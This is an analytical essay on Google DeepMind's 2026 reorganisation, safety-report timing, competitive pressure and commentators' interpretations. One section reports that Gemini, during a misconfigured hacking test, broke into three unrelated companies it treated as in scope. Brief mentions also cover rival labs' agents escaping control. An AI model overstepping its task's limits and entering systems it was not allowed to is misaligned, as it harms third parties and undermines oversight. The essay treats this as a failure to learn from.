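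Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was "generally available". The public had been using the model since March, but Google still classed it as a preview, so the deadline for the full report depended on a label that Google controlled.

In an open letter on 29 August 2025, a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its international safety commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and TIME first reported it. Google had already published the technical report by then, so the dispute was about the delay.

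Google may have finished its tests before March and been slow to write them up, in which case the delay did not make the model more dangerous. But outsiders could not check the work until the model was already in wide use, which defeats much of the purpose of publishing it. The framework requires Google to assess a model before release but sets no deadline for publishing the results. Under it, Google "may" share information with outside organisations. Any duty to publish comes from separate promises and, increasingly, from the law.

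Google did better with the next generation. It released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and published a separate report that month assessing the model against the framework. Apollo Research was among the outside testers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also came out in the same month as the model, February.

| Model | First release outside Google | Safety document | Reported result |
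| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Model card, 16 April 2025 | Reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but no critical level |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Model card, 1 August 2025 | Reached the alert threshold for CBRN risk |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Framework report, November 2025 | Reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but no critical level |
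| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Model card, February 2026 | Reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but no critical level |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, to selected partners | Safety and security report, October 2026 | No significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research |

King told Axios in July 2026 that no model had reached the critical level in biology. That statement also covers the models that Google released between February and July.

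Gemini 4 Argon was the first major model Google announced after Kavukcuoglu took over. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, introduced it on 30 September as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reported for Axios that only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it for the time being. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an AFP story, described this as Google withholding its most powerful model from the public.

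There is a good safety argument for releasing a model to defenders first. If it can find weaknesses in software, defenders can repair them before attackers get the same help. The restriction was short, however. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach on 13 October, and Google began launching the Gemini 4 family at about the same time. Customers had waited a long time for a new top model, so Google had commercial reasons not to hold Argon back for longer.

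The Argon report runs to more than 90 pages and is far more detailed than anything Google published with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Besides the outside tests, Google examined how well its safeguards withstood attempts to break them. It also assessed CBRN risk against both the critical level and the new tracked level. The section on loss of control states the assumptions behind its conclusions, so critics can challenge those assumptions directly.

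Google followed a similar order with Gemini 4 Carbon. It announced the model on 28 October. Thirteen days later, on 10 November, it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

On this record, Google handled releases better in the first months under Kavukcuoglu than in the spring of 2025, though most of the improvement came before he took over. By November 2025, Google was already publishing its reports in the same month as its models. Hassabis was still chief executive then, though by some accounts Kavukcuoglu was running Gemini day to day. Google must also have begun the work behind the Argon report well before August, because so many tests take longer than eight weeks to design.

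Google may also be publishing more because of the law. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act now place obligations on companies that build frontier models, and the GovAI analysis connected the clearer procedures in version 3.1 with such duties. A company that cared less about catastrophic risk than it used to might still publish more about it if regulators required it to. A long report is good evidence that Google did the tests, but weaker evidence of what it would have done if a result had been bad.

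### Gemini in other companies' systems

In May 2026, Gemini entered the systems of three companies unrelated to a test of its hacking skills that it was undergoing. Irregular, the independent security firm running the test, had apparently set it up wrongly, which let the models reach the open internet. A Google vice-president for security engineering said that Gemini had treated the three sites as within the scope of its test, according to *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story republished by The Straits Times. Gemini reportedly took no information from the companies (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, Android Authority, 2026).

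The public learned of the intrusions from the Journal on 18 September, and Google then confirmed them. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed break-ins by their own models. TechSpot wrote in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) that Google had "kept it quiet for months".

Google's explanation is plausible, and the main error seems to have been Irregular's. Still, Gemini went beyond its task by mistake, doing something its developers did not want, and nobody stopped it in time. A more capable model could do serious damage through the same kind of mistake, even without a harmful aim. The case also complicates the argument for more outside testing, which gives Google a second opinion but adds the risk that another organisation will lose control of the model.

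The four-month silence did not violate the framework, under which Google aims to alert governments when a model has reached a critical capability level and poses a material risk to public safety that safeguards have not reduced. A less capable model that breaks into three companies falls outside that rule. A rule about incidents at any capability level would have covered this case, and would be useful because small accidents are often the first sign that a safeguard does not work.

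The reorganisation cannot explain the break-ins, because in May Hassabis was still chief executive and the responsibility team was still in the laboratory. Google did not disclose them during most of the summer under Hassabis or the first six weeks under Kavukcuoglu. If Google learned of the break-ins promptly, both managements could have disclosed them before a newspaper did.

### Outside ratings and the promised auditors

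The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades leading AI companies in its AI Safety Index. Its reviewers look at risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They gave Google DeepMind a C- in July 2025 and a C in December 2025. Anthropic came first both times with a C+.

Part of the difference between the two companies came from how much they reported. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated the account of CBRN tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed and Anthropic's account for Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed. Anthropic's account covered more than ten evaluations, including a trial of how much the model helped people trying to acquire bioweapons. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported no such tests.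 The indicator's November edition again looked at whether companies had explained the scope and methods of their tests.

Such ratings reward documentation, so a company could raise its grade by writing up the same tests at greater length. They are still useful, because a company that describes its methods lets outside experts look for flaws. Both sets of grades predate the reorganisation, so they can serve as a baseline for judging Google under Kavukcuoglu, but they cannot show whether he has made its safety practice better or worse.

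An auditor could examine much that the institute's reviewers cannot see. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

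The auditor is the bigger change for Google because it already has several teams it could count as an internal safety team. Under its current framework, Google involves outside experts "as needed". The GovAI analysis objected that Google does not specify when it would involve them, what their role would be or what they could see. Anthropic, by contrast, has said it will seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

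An auditor with enough access could fill in most of the last column of the table above. It could ask to see the alert thresholds and any changes to them, find out who approved the last response plan, and interview testers without their managers in the room. An auditor that saw only finished reports would learn little more than the public does. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might be expected to check them.

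## The competitive pressure on Google when it reorganised

Google replaced the head of its laboratory when its best public Gemini model trailed those of at least five competitors, the next one was late, and senior engineers were leaving. The commercial case for the change was that one person with clear authority over Gemini could put Google back in the lead sooner. The dates and figures confirm the pressure, but they fit less well with the idea that Hassabis lost his job because a model was late.

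### How Google lost its lead

On 18 November 2025, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai introduced Gemini 3, which they called Google's most intelligent model (*A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, 2025). Nolan wrote that it outperformed all its rivals. OpenAI declared a "code red", as Google had done when ChatGPT came out three years earlier.

Google soon lost its lead when Anthropic and OpenAI released better models, and in April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which was more powerful still. Cai reported that Pichai and his colleagues emphasised Gemini's low cost rather than its capability at Google's developer conference in May. They also presented Gemini 3.5 Pro, the new top model, and promised to release it in June.

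Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and Nolan counted three missed deadlines in all. On 16 July Bloomberg reported that the model was months behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026). Google released three of its smaller, cheaper Flash models over the summer, and a spokesperson said in August that 3.5 Pro was still in testing. Google never released the model Mills described as "widely expected to be Gemini 3.5 Pro".

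Micah Hill-Smith runs Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models and combines the results into an index. He told Nolan in August that Google's strongest released model was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. The table shows Google's place on the index over time.

| Date | Google's best model | Place on the index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | First, briefly |
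| August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Behind at least five other companies |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with Google among the top three laboratories |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | First |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 |

Argon was Google's first model above the Flash class in more than seven months, according to Artificial Analysis. On the day Google announced it, Bloomberg reported that some employees had found it disappointing in internal tests. Google called this inaccurate. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google back in first place, though only selected customers could use Carbon at the time.

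Google has therefore caught up, though it does not lead everywhere. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave Neon 61 points on 18 November, one more than Carbon. On 22 November, Carbon, Argon and Neon held the top three places for text on Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers (杨, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 still led Arena's ranking of agents, with Neon second.

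### The weakness in coding

Google did not say publicly why Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, but the reported explanations mostly concern coding. In *Google’s next Gemini upgrade might not arrive as soon as expected*, Pal (2026) attributed the delay to missed internal coding goals. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in August that Google had held the model back for two months after its own tests showed it trailing competitors in areas such as coding.

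Three engineers at the laboratory told Nolan that Google had failed to make coding a priority. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search business and trying to beat ChatGPT at conversation. The engineer said that months had passed "by the time you realize something like that." A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding and agents, and said its teams were working on both.

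Coding turned out to matter far beyond software companies, because an agent that can write and run programs can also sort files or build a spreadsheet. A company with a good coding model therefore has most of what it needs to sell agents to office workers. Anthropic built Cowork, its agent for people who do not program, on the same technology as Claude Code, its tool for programmers.

Google's models have improved a lot since then. Scores on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests whether an agent can complete tasks through a computer's command line, rose from about 4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 57 per cent for Argon. By November, Neon was level with Anthropic's best models on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, and it cost $6.86 a task, compared with $15.47 for Claude Fable 5.2.

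Six current and former members of the laboratory told Axios in July that low morale was one cause of the delay, according to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌旗舰大模型难产背后* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Axios report. Some attributed the low morale to the Pentagon agreement and others to always being a step behind. Google denied that morale was holding back its models. The morale explanation is compatible with the coding one, since people who think they are losing may work less well, but only the coding explanation is supported by benchmark results.

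### How well the delays explain the change of leader

Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* noted that Google did not attribute the leadership change to late models. The closest Pichai came in his message was saying that the company was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve". For *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Cai (2026) interviewed seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development, who gave a more commercial account. Cai concluded from these interviews that the reorganisation was part of Google's effort to have the best model.

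That is believable, but the delays are a poor reason for preferring Kavukcuoglu to Hassabis. Five of Cai's sources confirmed that Kavukcuoglu had been running model development for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis had left his deputies to manage most of Gemini soon after the project began in 2023. If so, Kavukcuoglu was in charge when Google neglected coding and missed the dates in June and July, as well as when Gemini 3 took the lead. Google would probably not have promoted him if it had been looking for someone to blame.

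The delays may explain when Google made the change better than why it chose Kavukcuoglu. One of Nolan's engineers said that when something at Google was "significantly underperforming", the company usually responded with a big reorganisation that set new priorities and divided computing power differently. Kavukcuoglu was already doing the work, and a failed launch would have given Pichai a reason to stop waiting and give him the authority too. This also fits the claim by people close to Hassabis that Hassabis had been on his way out of the job for a year.

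The new structure contributed little to Google's recovery. Argon appeared eight weeks after Kavukcuoglu took over, and Pichai had said in July that Google was already training Gemini 4. Training such a model takes months, and decisions about its size and data are made before training starts. Kavukcuoglu may deserve credit for Gemini 4, but mostly for work he did while Hassabis was still chief executive.

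The Gemini app kept gaining users while Google's best model was falling behind. It had 650 million monthly users when Gemini 3 came out and more than 950 million by August 2026, according to Pichai and Hassabis. Hill-Smith said that a lead in models was close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google "could end up doing very well in the AI race overall" without one, because it also has its own chips, a cloud business and popular products. Falling behind was therefore less dangerous for Google than for its main rivals, so its hurry was partly a choice.

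### The people who left

Dean, Oriol Vinyals and Noam Shazeer had co-led Gemini's development, and Google lost all three within about two months. Shazeer went to OpenAI in June, less than two years after Google had paid billions of dollars to hire him and his team from the start-up he ran. The same week, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, said he was joining Anthropic.

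Nolan's anonymous sources attributed the departures in general to aggressive recruiting by cash-rich rivals, some researchers' frustration at being behind, and others' desire for shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. None of these reasons was about catastrophic risk. The sources were describing their colleagues' motives, so their account is weak evidence about Shazeer or Jumper in particular.

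On 5 August Dean left with Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that will work on machine learning, science and engineering. Directors of such a company may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Pichai wrote that Dean wanted to try something new. According to Axios, Dean told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests" and that leaving a public company gave him more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries. Cade Metz, who covered the departure for the New York Times, thought Dean was drawn by venture capital and the chance to run his own company, according to The Week's *Google*.

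Google invested in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power, so Dean's departure is not a loss to a rival in the way Shazeer's was. A spokesperson said Dean's departure and Hassabis's new role were unconnected, although Google announced them on the same day. But Dean's own explanation points to a conflict between research and profit at Google, like the one Hassabis's former colleagues described.

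Google responded to talk of an exodus by saying that it had lost a smaller share of its AI staff in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90 per cent of people offered AI jobs had accepted. Both claims could be true even if the company were losing many of its most important people, because Shazeer's departure has the same weight in an attrition rate as a new graduate's.

Those who stayed were working hard. One engineer told Nolan about "pushing 60-hour weeks for quite a long time" and said that constant crunch time burned people out. Another described large bonuses for staff Google wanted to keep. Google responded that AI was an intensely competitive field and pointed to researchers who had said publicly that they were excited about the work.

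### Brin, the cloud business and the money

Sergey Brin has no executive title at Google, but he played a large part in the push to catch up. In April, as Anthropic was previewing Mythos, he told hundreds of employees at a meeting that the laboratory had to move faster, according to one of Cai's sources. Two sources said he had urged key staff to commit fully to Gemini, and another said he backed Kavukcuoglu. According to the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin, the Financial Times reported that Brin and Kavukcuoglu sat near each other in Mountain View, and that Brin was testing models and discussing their technical direction. Google declined to answer Cai's questions about Brin.

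Brin also used his standing as a co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, one source told Cai. His influence is hard to account for because he is outside the reporting lines. If he asks for more chips for a project and a safety researcher needs the same chips, nobody can trace the decision through the organisation chart, and the researcher may never learn of it.

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) chips are scarce, and the laboratory competes with Google Cloud for them. Another of Cai's sources said that Cloud's leaders welcomed Kavukcuoglu partly because they expected him to ease this conflict. Cloud's revenue had risen 82 per cent, so they had grounds for wanting more chips. But when someone asked Pichai in July how he balanced the laboratory's needs with Cloud's, he said that "our first priority" was what Google needed "to compete at the frontier in terms of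 AGI development" (9to5Google, 2026).

In July, Axios put Alphabet's expected spending for 2026 at $190 billion, and in August Arjun Kharpal of CNBC put it at $205 billion. Even the lower figure is more than two and a half times the $75 billion Alphabet had planned for 2025. Its free cash flow, the money left over after running costs and investment, had turned negative, largely because of AI. Investors could accept this more easily from a company with the best model than from one that had just missed a launch.

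Alphabet's shares fell 4 per cent after the announcement on 5 August. Investors did not see the new arrangement as a solution to Google's troubles, at least that day. The fall does not show what they thought of Kavukcuoglu, because they learned at almost the same time that Dean and three other well-known engineers were leaving.

### How the pressure could reach safety work

Competition can weaken safety work even if nobody at Google comes to care less about catastrophic risk. It can lead Google to give safety teams fewer staff and chips, allow less time for tests, and be less willing to hold back a model.

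Safety researchers use the same chips as everyone else. Testers run a model thousands of times, and alignment researchers train models to study how they go wrong. Google clearly moved resources towards catching up. Pichai said it had moved chips, and one of Nolan's engineers said coding was now in "big focus". But Nolan's engineers did not say that safety teams had lost people or computing power. The resources could equally have come from the side projects that the laboratory used to encourage.

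Google planned to move one group of safety staff, the responsibility team, to another division rather than to Gemini work. The timing suggests that the move was linked to the leadership change. At a meeting of the whole laboratory on 6 August, one day after the announcement, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several "nontechnical" teams were moving into the parent company, two people told Cai. They did not say which teams. If the responsibility team was among them, Google planned its transfer as part of the same reorganisation, and Hassabis helped to announce it.

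There is better evidence that competition changed what Google was trying to build. The report that Brin pushed for recursive self-improvement rests on a single anonymous source, but Kavukcuoglu said on the record in November that self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's progress. Google's Frontier Safety Framework treats automated AI research as a possible route to severe harm. So even if safety teams kept all their computing power, they had more to do, because the company was putting more effort into one of the abilities they have to guard against.

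Testing time is the easiest thing to cut. If training overruns by three weeks and the launch date stays the same, the testers lose three weeks. A tester at the end of a 60-hour week is also more likely to accept a convenient explanation for an odd result. As far as Nolan reported, the engineer who described those weeks did not work on safety, and none of Nolan's sources described a shortened test.

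The pace of releases is circumstantial evidence that testing may have become quicker. Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, and each needed at least a decision about how much to test. But the models were closely related, and the framework lets Google reuse much of an earlier assessment if a new version has not become more dangerous. The long report on Argon shows that Google tested the first of the four extensively. Google has not published how many days the testers had for each model or whether they asked for more, which would settle the question.

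Competitive pressure may also make a company less willing to delay a launch. Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, its most important model, for months and then dropped it, despite heavy press coverage and competitors pulling ahead. The reported reason was that the model was not good enough at tasks such as coding. Holding back a model that would have embarrassed it shows little about whether Google would hold back an excellent model that was dangerous. OpenAI faced something closer to that choice in September, when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over what Mills called security issues.

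Argon is more useful evidence, because Google finally had a competitive model and still gave it only to cyber defenders at first. Google also took part in the American government's voluntary pre-release checks and promised wider access after more testing. Commercial pressure on the company was about as high then as it had been all year. Mills suggested that the extra time might help Google while OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their own agents had misbehaved.

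Google limited Argon and Carbon to selected users for about two weeks each before opening them more widely, but released Neon to the public on launch day. A sceptic could conclude that Google became less cautious as the race went on. However, Neon scored only a point higher than Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index, so Google may have judged that it gave attackers little they did not already have. A future Gemini model with much stronger cyber or biological capabilities would be a harder test of Google's caution, especially if a competitor were about to release its own.

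## What commentators concluded, and how much a reorganisation can prove

Most commentators on the August changes wrote about products, talent and Google's place in the race. Axios collected three typical outside reactions. Peter J. Liu, a former Google employee, predicted that more talent would leave. Rohan Anil, a former distinguished engineer there, wrote that it was "so over" for the company. Dan Shipper, who runs the subscription business Every, said Google had to catch up in coding. Late in the month, as news spread that the responsibility team was about to move, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) was still about departures.

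*A secret AI framework won’t work*, that week's issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported extensively on AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's control. But the two opinions it quoted about Google, from Joshua Achiam and the research firm SemiAnalysis, were both about the laboratory's prospects rather than catastrophic risk.

Much of the commentary appeared within ten days of 5 August, well before the public learned of the plan for the responsibility team, so its writers were judging only the change of leader. They reached roughly four overlapping interpretations, and several people hold parts of more than one.

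### Competition now outranks catastrophic risk

Few commentators stated this view outright. A forecaster who had worked at Google from 2014 to 2022 came close in FutureSearch's *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era*, written on the day of the announcement. The forecaster argued that with a senior vice president in charge instead of a chief executive, there were "no barriers" to the laboratory doing any business that Google does. Google's models would then have less governance than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's non-profit foundation controls the company's board and has sole authority over safety decisions.

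Nilay Patel and Hayden Field made a more personal version of the argument in *Does Google even want to win at AI?*, an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder. Patel, the host, called Hassabis and Dean moral leaders who had kept Google from doing a lot of things. Field, who reports on AI for The Verge, doubted that Kavukcuoglu would take over that role because she saw him as "a product guy". One of her sources at Google said that Dean had been one of the last people there willing to speak out about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

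Field also suggested how a change of leader might alter daily work. She had visited the London office several times and liked that it felt less urgent than other AI companies. She speculated that Pichai may have grown tired of the slower pace and wanted research only if it led to something he could track. Long-term research on how models fail would be among the first work to suffer under such a policy.

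All of this assumes that the laboratory's caution depended on a few people with the standing to object, and that those people have now lost their power. Some members of the responsibility team feared that they would miss dangers after their move, which adds the premise that the testers are in a weaker position too. Their worry bears more directly on catastrophic risk than anything Field or Patel said, because they ran the tests.

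The best reply is in FutureSearch's own history of the safeguards. Drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, the author reports that the 2014 agreement gave an ethics board, rather than Google, control of any AGI DeepMind built. That protection failed, as did the plan for a separate company and the pledge on weapons. Hassabis was running the laboratory throughout, and it is hard to name anything that his title of chief executive prevented.

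Much of the argument is also about military use. FutureSearch's accompanying forecast in August was a 66 per cent chance that someone would credibly report a Gemini model in a weapons or targeting role by the end of 2027. The estimate was 36 per cent when the author reran it in November. Like the end of the weapons pledge, such a report would reveal little about how carefully Google tests for CBRN risk.

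### Hassabis gained time to make AGI go well

Pichai and Hassabis gave this explanation, and Mallaby supported it. In *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's reporting, 赵 cites Mallaby as saying that Hassabis had been acting as an AI statesman for some time and that the change made this official. DeepMind's mission was always to solve AGI and then use it to solve everything else. Mallaby thinks DeepMind has largely finished the first part, so it makes sense for Hassabis to turn from the science to its effects on society.

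Albergotti's two sources said Hassabis got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Albergotti himself listed preventing AI from accidentally causing catastrophic harm among Hassabis's real passions, alongside solving scientific puzzles. In a post that Transformer quoted, Achiam, OpenAI's former futurist, predicted that more of the field's early leaders would give up what look like the most important jobs to bet on whatever they think will matter most. He thought it was a mistake to treat the changes as bad news for the laboratory.

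This reading is reassuring about catastrophic risk only if Hassabis spends the time he has gained on reducing that risk. Field expected him to spend it on biology and drug discovery, and said there was a big difference between that and pursuing AGI. Some who welcomed the change hoped he would do so. TechFinitive's *Google AI shakeup is good news for all of us* quotes Hassabis as saying that "science is where AI does unequivocal good", and expresses hope for cures for disease. Such cures would be a great benefit, but they would not make future Gemini models easier to control.

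The argument also depends on Hassabis being able to do more for safety as an adviser than as head of the laboratory. Mallaby's premise that researchers have nearly solved AGI could also be a reason to stay. If it is true, decisions about how to train and release AGI are close too, and the person who runs a leading laboratory will make many of them. Someone who believed this might keep the job for another two years. But a chief executive can make only one company safer, while a successful regulator could hold every company to the same rules, and Hassabis seems to be betting on regulation.

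He did not need to change jobs to start work on his standards body, however. According to 赵, he proposed it in July, while he was still chief executive, and had already discussed it with politicians in several countries. FutureSearch's author increasingly expects the new role to be ceremonial, while Field reported what she called a rumour that he had wanted to leave altogether and might do so later. According to FutureSearch, he still held both new titles in mid-November.

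Even if Hassabis uses his time as supporters of this reading hope, competition could still have more influence on the laboratory's decisions than before. He might be persuading governments to regulate AI while his successor shortens safety tests.

### A commercial repair that says little about safety

Counterpoint Research's *Google's AI Strategy is in its own 'Discovery Loop'* (2026) interpreted the reorganisation commercially. It said Google had turned a research laboratory into "a P&L", a unit judged by its profit and loss, and would now measure success by Gemini 4 and sales to businesses. The executive who told Albergotti that people at Google expected the change to speed up AI development took a similar view.

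*Google: LLM Frontier Over AGI Dreams*, a newsletter post by a former Google employee who owns shares in the company, makes the fullest case. It argues that small research groups were good at finding new ideas, but that large teams had the advantage once it was clear that bigger language models worked. By its account, DeepMind recruited academics, who worked in groups of two or three and cared about being the first or last author on a paper because those positions earned promotions. OpenAI dropped the title of research scientist, hired strong engineers who had often published nothing, and put large teams on one system.

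On this account, a laboratory that makes the switch loses its explorers. OpenAI lost Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Meta lost Yann LeCun. Google kept its own for longer by declaring an emergency and asking them to help. According to the Financial Times, as quoted in the post, the laboratory moved John Jumper and his AlphaFold colleague Jonas Adler to a "Code Strike" team to improve Gemini's coding, and both then left for Anthropic. The author thinks Pichai was unwilling to bet the company on reaching the singularity, so he left that to Hassabis and gave everyone else the more ordinary job of making Gemini competitive.

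Shipper had pointed to the same difference of interests in his comment to Axios. Hassabis thought that research on world models, AI systems that learn how an environment behaves, mattered more in the long run than coding. A company can settle that dispute in favour of coding without deciding anything about catastrophic risk. This reading is attractive because it explains the timing, the choice of Kavukcuoglu and Google Cloud's approval without assuming anything about safety.

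The view that Google's motive was commercial is weaker when used to argue that safety is unaffected, because part of the slowness Google wanted to fix came from caution. Google presented its chatbot LaMDA in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it from the public. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, later said that executives feared embarrassing or dangerous answers and doubted that people would use a chatbot that often made things up. SemiAnalysis gives a less flattering reason, that Google was afraid of disrupting its own search business.

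Whichever motive was stronger, a manager whom Google has told to speed up will find it hard to remove only the bad reasons for delay. On a project schedule, a delay for another month of tests looks much the same as a delay to protect the search business. A reorganisation meant to fix a commercial problem can therefore reduce safety without anyone intending it. Whether this one did depends on what happened to the tests.

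### Google is leaving the frontier

SemiAnalysis, which studies chips and AI, took the gloomiest view of Google's research. Two days after the announcement, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its odds of having the best model again had "dropped to zero". GCP is Google Cloud Platform, which rents out computing power.

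Their main evidence was what Google does with its chips. They estimated that Google was selling Anthropic more than 20 per cent of the TPUs it would ship between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027, in addition to the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic rents. They put Gemini's revenue at an annual rate of $12 billion. By the end of 2027, they expected Google Cloud to take in more than $73 billion a year from other companies' AI, plus $120 billion from chip sales. Given these sums, they thought Google's management had decided that staying at the frontier was not worth the cost.

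Pesce was kinder in *And Then There Were Two*, concluding from the same figures that Google had profited very well from the Transformer, though not as a frontier laboratory. Tech Brew's *Google’s AI godfathers are logging off* described a company gradually rebuilding itself around selling computing power to its rivals. If they were right, how Google weighs catastrophic risk would matter less, because other companies would build the most dangerous models.

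The forecast proved wrong within three months. On 28 October, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index, which SemiAnalysis had used to show how far Google had fallen. Field had been more careful in August, when she said that talk of zero odds was "putting the cart before the horse" and reminded listeners that Gemini 3 had led the field only months earlier. FutureSearch made a similar mistake to SemiAnalysis, but it gave a range and later graded its forecast in public. In August it had named June 2027 as the most likely release date for Gemini 4, with an 80 per cent interval that began in March 2027, but Google released the model in October 2026.

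Both forecasters were right that Google was behind and that senior people were leaving. But departures may be a poor guide to a laboratory's future. FutureSearch cites Mike Frantzen's analysis of 157 model releases and 171 moves by senior staff, in which laboratories that lost more senior people went on to build better models than similar laboratories did, probably because everyone recruits from the most successful laboratories. M.G. Siegler, who writes about technology at Spyglass, thought even at the time that the news was perhaps less dire than it seemed.

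A milder version of this reading, in which Google stays at the frontier but its laboratory stops being independent, has held up better. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reported worries among several engineers that the longstanding firewall between the laboratory and Google was breaking down, which Google disputed. FutureSearch estimated a 75 per cent chance that the laboratory would still be a distinct unit at the end of 2027, and a 21 per cent chance that Google would merge or dissolve it. If this version is right, the priorities of Google's management matter more than before, because they apply directly to one of the most capable models in the world.

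Google's choices could still have done harm if it had fallen behind its competitors. Google defines its critical level for CBRN risk by comparison with a world without generative AI, so a model can reach that level even if it ranks second or eighth.

### How far one event can change an opinion

An event is evidence for an interpretation only if it was more likely under that interpretation than under the others. The leadership change fits all four interpretations, so people who asked only whether it fit the one they favoured could each see it as confirming what they already thought.

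The four readings can also be true together, so it helps to test the claim about priorities with two mutually exclusive possibilities. Either Google's management gives catastrophic risk less weight than it did at the start of 2025, or it does not. The comparison with early 2025 matters because competition may have outranked catastrophic risk for years, in which case the reorganisation reflects existing priorities rather than a change in them.

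In an invented example, catastrophic risk has lost priority at 100 of 200 companies like Google. Sixty of those 100 companies replace the head of their AI laboratory, as do 40 of the others, because a model was late or the head was tired of the job. Catastrophic risk has therefore lost priority at 60 of the 100 companies that replaced their head. An observer who knows only that a company has done so should raise their estimate that risk has lost priority there from 50 per cent to 60 per cent.

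The odds after an event are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the event if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5, so even odds become 3 to 2, a probability of 60 per cent. The ratio is small because the leadership change has other good explanations.

The same arithmetic shows why commentators stayed so far apart. Someone who initially saw a 20 per cent chance that Google had downgraded catastrophic risk should move to about 27 per cent, while someone who started at 80 per cent should move to about 86. Both have treated the evidence correctly, but they still disagree almost as much as before because their views of Google were already so different in July.

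The change of leader and the planned transfer of the responsibility team were probably parts of one reorganisation, and a company already rearranging its laboratory for ordinary reasons is likely to move some support teams as well. The transfer should therefore count as weaker evidence than the change of leader. If, given the change of leader, the transfer had a probability of 0.55 under the claim and 0.45 without it, the two events together would raise even odds to about 65 per cent. Two independent events with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise them to 69 per cent.

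An observer is using the evidence fairly only if the opposite decision would have moved their estimate the other way. If replacing Hassabis raises the estimate to 60 per cent, then keeping him would have lowered it, with these numbers to 40 per cent. An observer who would have been just as worried if nothing had changed has learned nothing from the change. Similarly, a critic who says that testers lose their independence inside the laboratory, because they work for the people who ship the models, cannot also treat their removal from it as a clear sign of neglect. Google moved some responsibility staff into the laboratory in April 2024 and planned to move a responsibility team out of it in 2026, and a critic who counts every such move as bad news cannot use any of them as evidence.

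### Which evidence is worth more

Some kinds of evidence would have a much larger ratio than a change of leader. All the numbers in the table are again invented, and each row starts from 50 per cent.

| Event | Probability if catastrophic risk lost priority | Probability if it did not | New estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google states that its mission has not changed | 0.95 | 0.98 | 49% |
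| The new head of the laboratory gets a lesser title | 0.50 | 0.45 | 53% |
| Google changes who reports to whom | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
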